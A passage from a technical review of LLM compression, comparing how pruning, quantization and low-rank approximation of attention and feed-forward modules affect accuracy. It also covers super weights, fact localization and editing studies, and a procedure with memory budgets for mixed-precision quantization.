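L has r columns and R has r rows, so the model stores r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to find the factors, splits W into independent directions and gives each a singular value, which measures its strength. The approximation keeps the r strongest directions and works well if a few directions hold most of the matrix's energy, the sum of the squared singular values.

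*LoRAP* (Li, Tang and Zhang, 2024) measured how many directions each matrix of LLaMA-7B needs to keep 80% of its energy. It then repeated the measurement after multiplying each column by the typical size of its input, as Wanda does. The last column of the table below converts the weighted result into storage, using the dimensions of each matrix.

| Matrix | Directions needed | Directions needed, weighted by input | Numbers stored, share of original |
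|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 17% | 6% | 12% |
| Key | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Value | 44% | 42% | 84% |
| Attention output | 46% | 30% | 59% |
| Gate | 53% | 52% | 72% |
| Up-projection | 54% | 54% | 73% |
| Down-projection | 64% | 60% | 82% |

In terms of storage, it is mainly the query and key matrices that have the low-rank structure Li and colleagues attribute to attention but not to feed-forward modules. The value matrix needs about as large a share of its original storage as the feed-forward down-projection does.

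Li and colleagues attribute the structure to attention heads. The heads work independently, so their weights differ in size and a few rows can dominate the matrix. The weights of feed-forward modules are more evenly spread. This is at best part of the explanation, since the value matrix also consists of heads.

They also halved either the attention modules or the feed-forward modules and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where the intact model scores 12.6:

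| Method | Attention halved | Feed-forward halved |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting heads or channels | 458.9 | 32.6 |
| Low-rank approximation, weighted by input | 19.5 | 225.1 |

Attention is far more sensitive than feed-forward modules when the method deletes whole heads, but far less sensitive when it reduces rank. The ranking therefore reverses even between two methods that reduce the number of weights without quantizing them. The low-rank comparison favors attention because halving the feed-forward modules removes twice as many weights as halving attention, and because the attention run gave the value and output matrices three times as many parameters as the query and key matrices. But unweighted decomposition without this uneven allocation gave the same order, with a perplexity of 345 for attention and 14,554 for feed-forward modules.

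Dividing the parameters unequally among the attention matrices also improved accuracy. When Li and colleagues compressed the whole model by half, an equal split gave an average accuracy of 40.7% on seven tests, including BoolQ, PIQA and Winogrande. Giving the value and output matrices three times as many parameters as the query and key matrices raised the average to 47.3%.

Xu offers a theoretical reason to protect these two matrices. An error in the values passes through the output matrix and into the residual without any nonlinear step in between. With V for the values, W for the output matrix and Δ for the error in each, the combined error is at most

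‖V‖ ‖ΔW‖ + ‖ΔV‖ ‖W‖ + ‖ΔV‖ ‖ΔW‖

(This version does not distinguish between the two norms Xu uses.) Errors in the queries and keys only change how much weight each token receives. Xu therefore argues that the value path accounts for most of attention's sensitivity, but compressed all four attention matrices together instead of testing them separately. The argument also does not establish how much it damages the model when the softmax selects the wrong tokens.

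Tests on separate matrices support Xu's view for Llama models but not for GPT-2. In Llama 2 7B, Basu and colleagues used Wanda to prune half the weights in one matrix type at a time. Pruning the gate matrix raised perplexity the most, by 0.28, followed by the value matrix. Pruning the key matrix raised it the least, by 0.04. In GPT-2, where they used a harsher method, the value matrix was the least sensitive. They recommend compressing keys and values first in any architecture, which conflicts with their finding that the value matrix was the second most sensitive in Llama 2.

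Xu also tried to predict the loss of accuracy from the weights alone, using a measure called stable rank:

stable rank = (sum of all squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

An approximation that keeps k directions of a matrix with stable rank ρ loses at least a share 1 − k/ρ of the matrix's energy. For example, keeping 40 directions of a matrix with a stable rank of 100 loses at least 60% of its energy. Predictions made by multiplying the share of weights kept by the average stable rank had a correlation with the actual loss of accuracy of up to 0.89 for attention modules and 0.84 for feed-forward modules.

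These correlations probably overstate how well the method would work on a new model. Each is based on only 16 compressed models, and Xu selected the best of more than 42 formulas. The theory also doesn't justify the product, because the bound depends on the number of directions kept *divided* by the stable rank.

### Super weights

A few individual weights matter more than entire matrices. In 2024, Yu and colleagues described "super weights", single weights in down-projections whose removal ruins a model. They found them by looking for activation spikes during one run of the model on a text. Output channel i of a down-projection is a weighted sum of its input channels:

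output_i = Σ_j W_ij × input_j

If input channel j and output channel i both have an extreme value, the weight W_ij probably links them. For example, an input of 500 and a weight of 0.8 contribute 400 to the output, far more than any ordinary pair. The model then carries this value from block to block. Owen and colleagues found that deleting such extreme values ruined Llama 2 7B, which helps explain why removing the weight that produces them is so harmful.

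Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, checked whether the positions depend on the text. In OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1.3 billion weights, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples. The researchers then set the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified to zero in five models:

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Winogrande before | Winogrande after |
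|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 | 47,951 | 61.6% | 49.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 | 42,024 | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 | 3,543 | 73.5% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.1 | infinite | 75.3% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.4 | infinite | 73.9% | 48.2% |

Deleting one weight out of 7 billion lowered Mistral's accuracy on Winogrande to chance. OLMo-7B was an exception and kept about 70% of its above-baseline accuracy, even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. Evidently, a model can lose the ability to predict text and still often rank two sentences correctly.

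Deleting the two largest weights in the down-projections of five other models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 in two sizes, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 9B) changed Winogrande accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse is not universal, but they chose the weights differently in these models, by size and without checking which ones produced activation spikes. The experiment therefore shows that a large weight need not be a super weight, but these models may still have some super weights. Repeating it with the spike method would settle the question.

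Super weights also show how much a pruning result depends on which weights are removed. Magnitude pruning keeps a super weight if it is among the largest in its module. A feed-forward module can therefore tolerate losing 30% of its weights in one test and fail after losing a single weight in another.

Llama 3.2 3B, one of the five unaffected models, is fragile when researchers choose the weights differently. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, scored every weight by combining its value with its gradient:

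score = −w × ∂L/∂w

For small changes in the loss L, this score estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight w were set to zero. Deleting about 1,500 weights with extreme scores, or 0.5 per million, brought the model's performance close to zero on most of the coding, mathematics and commonsense tests. Deleting the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient alone did less damage. The performance of Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B also collapsed after they lost at most two weights per million. On one math problem, the damaged Qwen model repeated the name "Greg" endlessly.

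Datta and colleagues had the models write out their answers, including on HellaSwag. These models might still do better than chance, as OLMo-7B did, on PIQA or Winogrande, where they only have to rank two options.

The score also predicts the effect of deletion imperfectly. According to the formula, deleting the weights with the most negative scores should lower the loss, but this ruined the models too. The estimate holds only for small changes, not for deleting many weights at once. Li and colleagues found a related problem with a simpler score. When they pruned LLaMA-7B to half its size, keeping the 1% of feed-forward channels with the lowest scores in place of some higher-scoring ones improved perplexity from 67.5 to 57.0.

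### The last block and the output matrix

Most of the weights that Datta and colleagues deleted were in the last blocks. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, found that the last block of Llama 2 7B is important almost entirely because of its feed-forward module. They measured perplexity on 100 samples from books:

| Removed from Llama 2 7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Last attention module | 7.65 |
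| Last feed-forward module | 12.35 |
| Whole last block | 13.37 |

Men and colleagues suggest that the last feed-forward module, together with the output matrix that follows it, works as part of the classifier that chooses the next token. This would explain why the last block is not redundant, although deep blocks generally are.

In GPT-2's last block, by contrast, Salfati did more damage by rounding attention than by rounding the feed-forward module. The results do not directly conflict, because the models and the type of damage differ. When Salfati skipped the last feed-forward module of Mistral 7B, perplexity rose by 3.05, which agrees with the Llama 2 result. Replacing the module's output with its average raised perplexity more, by 4.51, so the module's contribution must vary from token to token.

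The last block may be necessary and still do something fairly simple. Salfati replaced Mistral's last block, which has 218 million weights, with a single linear map of 6.3 million weights, and perplexity rose by only 1.71. But replacing five blocks in a row raised perplexity by 151, because each replacement changed the inputs on which the next had been fitted.

Namburi and colleagues found that accuracy fell nearly to the majority baseline after they pruned 20% of the output matrix. They tried deleting individual weights and groups of weights. They report that deleting groups was worse, but do not specify which method caused this drop.

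Each token has its own row in the output matrix, and its score is the dot product of that row and the model's final hidden vector. On BoolQ, the choice between "yes" and "no" so depends on just two rows, or 8,192 of the 131 million weights in Vicuna's output matrix. Deleting other tokens' rows could not change the answer, but deleting columns could, because it removes the same channels from every token's score. Some parts of the matrix are therefore more fragile than others, and Kwek and Yin's compression method uses this by removing the rows of rare tokens.

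## What compression damage shows about where capability is stored

If compressing one kind of module lowers a score more than compressing another, it is natural to conclude that the first holds more of what the test requires. Namburi and colleagues lean toward this reading when they describe lost accuracy as lost parametric knowledge, meaning knowledge held in the weights. Written out, the inference has four steps:

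1. Compressing module X lowers accuracy on a task more than compressing module Y.
2. The two compressions were equally severe.
3. Accuracy fell because compression destroyed something the module had stored.
4. X therefore stores more of what the task needs than Y does.

Only step 1 is a measurement. For Vicuna-7B, the inference leads to the conclusion that commonsense is stored in the attention modules if the method is pruning, and in the feed-forward modules if it is 8-bit quantization. Both experiments started from the same weights, so at least one of these conclusions is wrong. In a more extreme case, deleting one super weight reduced Mistral 7B's Winogrande accuracy to chance, even though a single number can't contain a model's commonsense.

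### Four rival explanations

A module may lose more accuracy simply because compression changed more of its weights. This could explain part of the feed-forward modules' larger loss under quantization, but not the pruning result, in which the smaller attention modules were more sensitive.

Some modules also turn small numerical errors into large ones, most clearly when activations spike. Llama 2 13B regained its Winogrande accuracy when only the activations of six modules returned to full precision, so the 8-bit weights still held the necessary information. The softmax in attention may amplify errors too.

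Redundancy can hide what a module stores. If two modules do the same job, deleting either one alone does not reduce accuracy, so it would look as if neither does that job. Llama 3 8B lost almost no accuracy without eight of its attention modules but a great deal without 16. This is consistent with redundancy among the modules, although the later removals also included modules with higher importance scores. Similarly, if feed-forward modules are overparameterized, they could hold most of a model's commonsense capability and still tolerate pruning better than attention modules.

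Finally, a task may need a module that carries information without storing it. Flan-T5's cross-attention and the output matrix are likely examples, since damaging either can cause wrong answers even if every stored fact is intact.

No compression experiment described so far rules out all four explanations. Interpretability researchers have looked for stored knowledge in other ways, and most of their evidence suggests that it is in the feed-forward modules.

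### Feed-forward modules as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, start from the formula for a feed-forward module without a gate:

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ) V

Each row of K is a "key" and the matching row of V is its "value" (unrelated to the keys and values in attention). The module takes the dot product of the token's vector x with each key, and the function f sets negative results to zero. This gives each key a coefficient. The module's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its key's coefficient. If a key responds to a certain kind of text and its value makes the words that usually follow more likely, the pair works like a memory entry.

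The researchers examined a 16-block model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs per block. They picked 160 keys at random and, for each one, found the 25 passages in the training data that gave it the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the passages. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. A key in the first block responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last block to text about television shows. Keys in the lower blocks mostly detected wording, while those in the upper blocks more often detected topics.

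To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied them by the output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then checked whether each value's highest-scoring token matched the next token in the passage that most strongly activated its key. The two almost never matched in the first ten blocks. From the eleventh block on, the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing.

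So the match is far better than chance, but more than 96% of the pairs fail this strict test. Single pairs also rarely determine the module's output. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a block, and in at least 68% of cases the module's top token differed from the top token of every individual pair. Combining hundreds of pairs may be one reason feed-forward modules tolerate the loss of scattered weights.

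The study did not examine attention modules, so whether they hold comparable memories remains open. Many of the patterns were word endings and topics rather than facts about the world. Researchers still use this account of feed-forward modules. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares feed-forward memories with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into parts that people can understand.

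### Tracing and rewriting facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, compared attention and feed-forward modules directly. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations. In the second they add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", which makes the right answer much less likely. The third run repeats the noisy one but puts back a saved activation at one place in the model:

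indirect effect = P(Seattle, noise with one activation restored) − P(Seattle, noise)

A large effect means the restored activation carried information needed for the answer. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring the whole representation of the last token of the subject's name in the 15th layer recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Attention had more effect at the end of the prompt, just before the answer.

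Meng and colleagues conclude that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the last token. If they are right, only the feed-forward modules store the fact, but the model needs both kinds of module to answer correctly, so pruning either kind could cause the same wrong answer.

Tracing shows where information was present during a calculation, which need not be where the weights store it. To test storage, the researchers rewrote facts by editing a single down-projection W. They took the vector k that enters the matrix at the last token of the subject's name, and searched for an output v that would make the model give a new answer. They then changed the matrix so that it turns k into v:

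W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C, much like H in SparseGPT, describes how the inputs vary together in ordinary text. Using C keeps the edit from changing the outputs for other inputs more than necessary.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested this method, ROME, on 7,500 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases (rounded) and in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects, such as other physicists, it gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the new answers but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. ROME worked best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject's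 name, which matches the tracing results.

This is good evidence that feed-forward weights can store facts. It is weaker evidence about PIQA or Winogrande, because Meng and colleagues studied statements that link a named subject to one correct answer. They say they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

### Looking for commonsense

Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, applied tracing and editing to commonsense judgments. GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL classified short statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" (true) and "Tree kicks ball" (false) as plausible or implausible. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL scored about 51% and 52% on the two sets of statements, and tracing found no clear pattern. After fine-tuning, it scored 77% and 74%, and tracing pointed to feed-forward modules in the early layers, somewhat earlier than the layers identified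 for facts.

The fine-tuning makes this result hard to interpret. Some training was necessary because a model that can only guess has no correct judgments to trace. But the training may also have created the pattern, in which case the pattern shows where GPT-2 learned this task and little about where it stored commonsense before fine-tuning.

Gupta and colleagues then edited the feed-forward weights to correct the fine-tuned model's mistakes. On one test set this raised GPT-2 XL's F1 score from 76.5% to 91.9%, while the better of two kinds of additional fine-tuning reached 80.9%. A closer check was less encouraging. The researchers took statements that both models had judged wrongly and added related ones:

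| GPT-2 XL | Before editing | After editing at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgments corrected | 0% | 87.9% |
| Paraphrases judged correctly | 33.6% | 37.4% |
| Supporting reasons judged correctly | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| Answers to other statements left unchanged | 100% | 58.2% |

The edit corrected most of the target statements but hardly improved judgments of their paraphrases. It did not improve judgments of the supporting reasons, such as "trees don't have legs" for "Tree kicks ball". It also changed about 42% of the answers that should have stayed the same. Editing at the subject instead raised accuracy on paraphrases to 47.9% but corrected only 72.1% of the targets. The edited weights clearly influence plausibility judgments, but if they stored the underlying knowledge, correcting a statement should also have corrected its paraphrases.

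A later study, *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024), varied the names in descriptions of everyday events to separate general knowledge from facts about particular people, then located what the variants had in common within the model. It found factual knowledge in the early and middle feed-forward modules, but commonsense knowledge spread across both feed-forward and attention modules. If that is right, pruning and quantization could each damage a different part of the same ability, which would make the reversal between them less puzzling.

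### Does successful editing reveal a location?

Meng and colleagues treated the success of their edits as support for the tracing results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing results and editing success are linked for individual facts. The study traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, and edited each one at several layers. If editing works best where a fact is stored, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to rewrite there.

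Tracing where a fact appeared to be stored did little to predict whether editing that layer would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits in layers 4 to 9 changed them easily.

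One weakness of this test is that ROME almost always succeeds. Its average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with other editing methods and other measures, such as success on paraphrases. They also tried erasing facts, which is closer to what pruning does. Across all their variants, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

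Hase and colleagues' explanation is that each layer adds information to the token's representation, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. They argue that causal tracing does identify where information is present in the calculation, but that this is a separate matter from where an edit would be most effective. They also note that tracing correctly identified the last token of the subject's name as the best place to edit on average.

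Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence for a closer link. For statements they corrected by editing at the verb, the tracing effect at the last verb token was 0.47, compared with 0.20 in a model corrected by fine-tuning. But an edit designed to change the output at one position would tend to increase that position's influence, even if the original knowledge was stored elsewhere.

Wang and Veitch (2025) have since strengthened the objection in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, a study of truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which, like Vicuna, derives from LLaMA-7B. An earlier method had picked the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of these heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same to 16 random heads had much less effect. That looked like strong evidence that the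 selected heads encode truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random heads now worked about as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training without restricting the edit to particular heads. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads each achieved the same effect when edited alone. The apparent location had depended on how good the edit was, much as the ranking of attention and feed-forward modules depends on the compression method.

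However, unlike compression, a trained edit adds new information to the model, so it can succeed in a place that previously held nothing relevant. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which rely on likelihoods, as scores on BoolQ, PIQA and Winogrande do. Wang and Veitch caution that this is not rigorous evidence of location either. An edit tests whether changing a module is enough to alter an answer, and pruning tests whether the answer depends on that module, but neither establishes that the module stores the knowledge.

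### Recalling facts and using the prompt

Another approach is to vary what the task requires. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2024) used SparseGPT to prune two whole OPT models and two whole LLaMA models, with 13 to 33 billion weights. They compared tasks that depend on stored facts with tasks that depend on the prompt.

In the closed-book tasks, the prompt contains only a question, and the model has to answer from memory. In the open-book tasks, the prompt also contains a text with the answer, though the model might still answer from memory. The overriding task prevents that by supplying a text with a made-up answer and counting only that answer as correct. In the learning tasks, the prompt gives 32 labeled lists of four numbers, and the model has to label a new list. The labels follow a randomly generated rule, so memorized facts can't help.

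The table shows the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the original, in relative terms. The researchers tested sparsity in steps of ten percentage points.

| Task | Source of the answer | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | Weights | 30% |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | Weights | 40% |
| TriviaQA, open-book | Prompt or weights | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, open-book | Prompt or weights | 60% |
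| DisentQA, overriding | Prompt only | 70% |
| Linear rule | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Small neural network as rule | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Decision tree as rule | Examples in the prompt | 70% |

Recall therefore suffers well before the ability to use the prompt. With Wanda, the limits were 30% for closed-book TriviaQA, 40% for open-book TriviaQA and 50% for the linear rule. The order was the same for two Pythia models and for structured pruning, although the limits were lower. Separately trained models of different sizes showed a similar pattern, so it is not peculiar to pruning. Going from the 30-billion-weight OPT model to the 13-billion one lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, while a 6.7-billion model was enough for the open-book and overriding tasks.

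Jin and colleagues conjecture that a model needs more weights for each additional independent fact, but that one fairly small mechanism could handle many tasks that rely on the prompt.

The 5% rule makes the learning tasks look somewhat more robust than they are. Two of them have only two possible labels, so guessing scores about 50%. If a model falls from 70% to 66.5%, it has lost 5% in relative terms but more than a sixth of its accuracy above chance. The question-answering tasks do not have this problem because a guess almost never matches the exact answer. Pruning may help in the overriding task by weakening the memory that competes with the text, and one pruned OPT model improved by 9.7% on that task.

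Jin and colleagues also pruned the attention and feed-forward modules of LLaMA-13B separately. On the linear-rule task, pruning either type had about the same effect at equal percentages. On closed-book TriviaQA, pruning 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered accuracy by 14% more than pruning 60% of the attention weights. This fits the view that feed-forward modules store facts, but the feed-forward pruning also removed about twice as many weights.

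Pruning the feed-forward modules did extra harm only to recall. Their size alone does not explain this, because they were just as large when the model learned the linear rule. Size could still matter if recall needs more weights than rule learning does, as Jin and colleagues suppose. A difference is also harder to detect on the linear task, because accuracy cannot fall far before it reaches chance.

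### What this implies for BoolQ, PIQA and Winogrande

BoolQ resembles an open-book task because it supplies a passage with each question, while PIQA and Winogrande are closer to closed-book tasks. Namburi and colleagues label the knowledge tested by BoolQ "mix" and the knowledge tested by PIQA and Winogrande "commonsense". Jin and colleagues' results suggest that BoolQ accuracy should be the last of the three to fall as pruning increases.

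It does not. In Vicuna, pruning attention lowered BoolQ accuracy far more than accuracy on the other two tests. Pruning the whole model doesn't produce the expected order either. With SparseGPT at 60% sparsity, the Llama 2 7B scores that Xiong and colleagues report correspond to about 72% of above-baseline accuracy on BoolQ and 80% on Winogrande, and at 70% sparsity to about 19% and 35%. (These shares use scores for the unpruned model from other studies, so they are approximate.)

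Several differences between the tests could explain this. BoolQ is sensitive to a drift toward "no", and most of its questions require some inference, whereas a model can often copy the answer to an open-book trivia question from the text. PIQA and Winogrande test commonsense, which a model may store more redundantly than trivia because it appears in training data in more forms. The data may mention the author of a particular novel only a few times, but it illustrates in many ways that a tin can doesn't inflate.

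A loss on BoolQ may therefore reflect damage to more than reading, and a loss on PIQA or Winogrande may reflect damage to more than stored knowledge. A version of BoolQ with passages that contradict what the model has memorized would better separate reading from stored knowledge. If the passage about Michigan's power plants were rewritten to say that the state has none, a model that relies on the passage would answer "no", while one that relies on memory would answer "yes".

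### What a convincing test would need

The strongest evidence would be a crossed pattern, which neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. For example, compressing the feed-forward modules might lower closed-book accuracy by 12 points and open-book accuracy by 4, while compressing attention lowered closed-book accuracy by 4 and open-book accuracy by 12. If one module were merely larger or more fragile, compressing it would tend to lower accuracy more on both tasks. Jin and colleagues found only half of this pattern, since no task in their module comparison lost more accuracy from attention pruning than from feed-forward pruning. Accuracy on both tasks should also start well above chance, because scores already near chance have little room to fall.

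The test should change the same number of weights in each kind of module and cause the same amount of numerical error. With y for a token's representation just after the module's residual addition, and y′ for the same representation after compression, the error could be measured as

relative error = ‖y′ − y‖ / ‖y‖

An experimenter can add random noise to equal numbers of weights and adjust its strength until the errors match. Pruning is less flexible because it changes each deleted weight by exactly that weight's value, so the experimenter would have to try different selections of weights to match the error.

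Equal errors at the module's output can still grow differently in later blocks, and each compression method has its own side effects. The crossed pattern therefore needs to appear under at least pruning and weight-only quantization. Quantizing the activations as well would reintroduce the activation spikes and make it hard to tell damage to the stored weights from damage to the calculation.

Experimenters need to test a range of compression levels because a function with a backup may seem unaffected until the backup fails too. They can distinguish storing a fact from carrying it to the output by asking the same questions with and without the answer in the prompt. If a model with compressed feed-forward modules fails a closed-book question but answers correctly once the prompt includes the fact, it can still move information and produce the answer, but it has lost either the stored fact or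 the means of retrieving it. Restoring activations one module at a time, as in causal tracing, could help tell which.

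## Testing a new model and deciding which modules to protect

Sensitivity rankings do not carry over reliably from one model to another. *MXSens* (2026) reports that rounding a single early layer distorted the final output most in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, but that the middle layers were more sensitive in Qwen1.5-7B. Anyone compressing a current open-weight model (one whose weights are public) should therefore test that model. About a dozen runs of the evaluation harness are enough for a first answer about which modules to protect.

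### The test procedure

The first step is to run the uncompressed model on BoolQ, PIQA and Winogrande, save the log-likelihood of every option for every question, and then run it again without changing anything. The log-likelihoods are needed because a real loss of two points on Winogrande looks like noise if only the average scores are saved. The second run shows how often hardware rounding alone changes an answer, so that these changes aren't counted as damage from compression. Even under very gentle compression, rounding makes a few right answers wrong and a nearly equal number of wrong answers right.

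The next step is to compress only the attention modules, and in a separate run only the feed-forward modules, using the method that will be deployed, with the same bit width, number of weights per scale, sample text and treatment of activations. Using a more convenient method can reverse the ranking of the modules. In Vicuna, 8-bit quantization and pruning gave opposite rankings. One warning sign is a large gap between the modules that disappears when the activations return to 16 bits.

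Both runs leave the rest of the model at full precision, but the finished model will be compressed throughout. In *MixQuant*, Misra, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) measured the error of the same matrix under 20 random assignments of bits to the layers before it, and found that the error varied by up to two or three orders of magnitude. The reverse runs, which compress the whole model and restore one kind of module at a time, are therefore worth adding. Without them, a problem may go unnoticed until the fully compressed model scores far below what the separate losses suggested.

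The runs should also change equal numbers of weights, or save equal numbers of bytes. Otherwise, the larger kind of module tends to look more sensitive, and the gap shrinks or reverses when the accuracy loss is divided by the number of weights. In a model shaped like LLaMA-7B, the attention modules have 2,147 million weights in total, and the feed-forward modules in every second block have 2,164 million. Comparing these two groups keeps the sizes nearly equal and still covers the full depth of the model.

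A good control for attention is to compress about five random sets of matrices, each with the same total number of weights as the attention modules, in separate runs. Without this control, any loss looks like a property of the chosen modules. If the score after compressing attention falls within the range of scores for the random sets, there is no evidence that attention is special. Random controls are also useful when choosing among modules of one kind, since removing random attention modules harmed Mistral far more than removing the lowest-scoring ones.

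It is best to compare the two compressed models with each other, using McNemar's paired test, at two or three levels of compression. Otherwise, chance differences can be mistaken for a ranking of the modules, and the order will tend to change between benchmarks or with a new sample text.

Finally, the tests should include a task with a long prompt and one with arithmetic, and the model should write out its answers. Commonsense scores can stay level while other abilities fail, as they did when researchers removed attention modules. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives an example with quantization. With most of the weights of the 120-billion-weight Super model at 4 bits, accuracy did not clearly change on three long-context tests but fell by about three points on a fourth, MRCR. MRCR asks for one of several nearly identical passages, which the model can tell apart only by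 their order.

The difficulty of the added task also matters. On MRCR, a quantized version of Super kept 95% of the original model's accuracy with two candidate passages, 92% with four and 96% with eight. The task was not easier with eight candidates, but the original model was right only 38% of the time, so it had less accuracy to lose.

Written answers also let testers measure output length and detect endless reasoning, which likelihood scoring can't reveal. In an earlier version of Super, quantization to 4 bits raised the share of simulated bank-support tasks with endless reasoning from 19.7% to 28.2%.

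### A memory budget for a 7-billion-weight model

The attention and feed-forward matrices of LLaMA-7B hold 6,476 million weights. With P_i for the number of weights in matrix i and b_i for its bits per weight, they occupy

memory in bytes = Σ P_i × b_i / 8

| Plan | Average bits | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at 4 bits | 4.00 | 3.24 GB |
| Value matrices at 8 bits, the rest at 4 | 4.33 | 3.51 GB |
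| Down-projections at 8 bits, the rest at 4 | 4.89 | 3.96 GB |
| Everything at 5 bits | 5.00 | 4.05 GB |
| All attention at 8 bits, the rest at 4 | 5.33 | 4.31 GB |

The figures leave out the scales, which add a quarter of a bit per weight in MXFP4 and half a bit in NVFP4. Including them would raise the size of the first plan to 3.44 or 3.64 GB, respectively. Keeping the token table and the output matrix at 16 bits adds another 0.52 GB.

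Protecting the down-projections adds 0.72 GB and protecting attention adds 1.07 GB, so attention has to recover about 1.5 times as much accuracy to match the down-projections per gigabyte. As an invented but plausible example, suppose that 4-bit quantization lowers average accuracy by 3 points, and that restoring the down-projections to 8 bits recovers 1.2 of those points while restoring attention recovers 1.5. The down-projections then recover 1.7 points per gigabyte and attention recovers 1.4, so protecting the down-projections uses memory more efficiently even though attention recovers more in total.

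Protecting the down-projections would be justified if, in a reverse run, restoring them to 8 bits helps more than restoring the same number of randomly chosen weights. This is plausible because their inputs contain the largest activations, which multiply any error in the weights. But if the damage comes from rounding those activations, extra bits for the weights won't repair it. It would then be better to leave a few modules' activations at full precision, as Yang and colleagues did, which takes up no additional storage.

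Keeping attention at 8 bits makes sense if weight-only quantization of the attention modules to 4 bits clearly lowers the score on BoolQ or the long-context task, and if returning them to 8 bits recovers enough of the loss to justify the extra memory. The Vicuna pruning results aren't enough to justify it, because pruning deletes weights and quantization only rounds them. Vicuna's near-perfect score with attention at 8 bits also doesn't show that 4 bits would be safe.

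Plans that add less memory are worth testing first. Raising a down-projection from 4 to 8 bits adds only 23 MB, so protecting the few with the largest spikes takes very little extra memory, as does keeping any super weights at 16 bits. The plan with 5 bits everywhere is also a useful control. If it does as well as protecting the down-projections, the benefit came from having more bits, regardless of where they were added.

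### How mixed-precision methods assign bits

A model with 32 blocks has 224 matrices, too many for every combination of bit widths to be tested by hand. Mixed-precision methods turn the choice into what mathematicians call a multiple-choice knapsack problem. Each matrix gets exactly one bit width, and the method looks for the assignment with the least total damage that fits the memory limit M:

minimize Σ d_i(b_i), subject to Σ P_i × b_i / 8 ≤ M

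Here d_i(b) is the estimated damage from storing matrix i in b bits. *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (2026) lists genetic algorithms, mathematical solvers and reinforcement learning among the ways to search for a good assignment. Estimating the damage is harder, because adding up separate scores assumes that the matrices do not affect one another.

Misra and colleagues try to make that assumption less harmful. For each matrix and each width from 3 to 8 bits, their method assigns random widths to all earlier matrices, quantizes them, and measures the squared error in the matrix's output relative to the size of the original output. It averages this error over ten random assignments. It also collects the statistics that AWQ or GPTQ needs from models quantized to a similar size, instead of from the original model.

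The assignment itself is simple. Every matrix starts at 3 bits, and the method repeatedly grants one more bit to the matrix with the highest score

score = [d(b) − d(b + 1)] / [P × (1 + γ(b − 3))]

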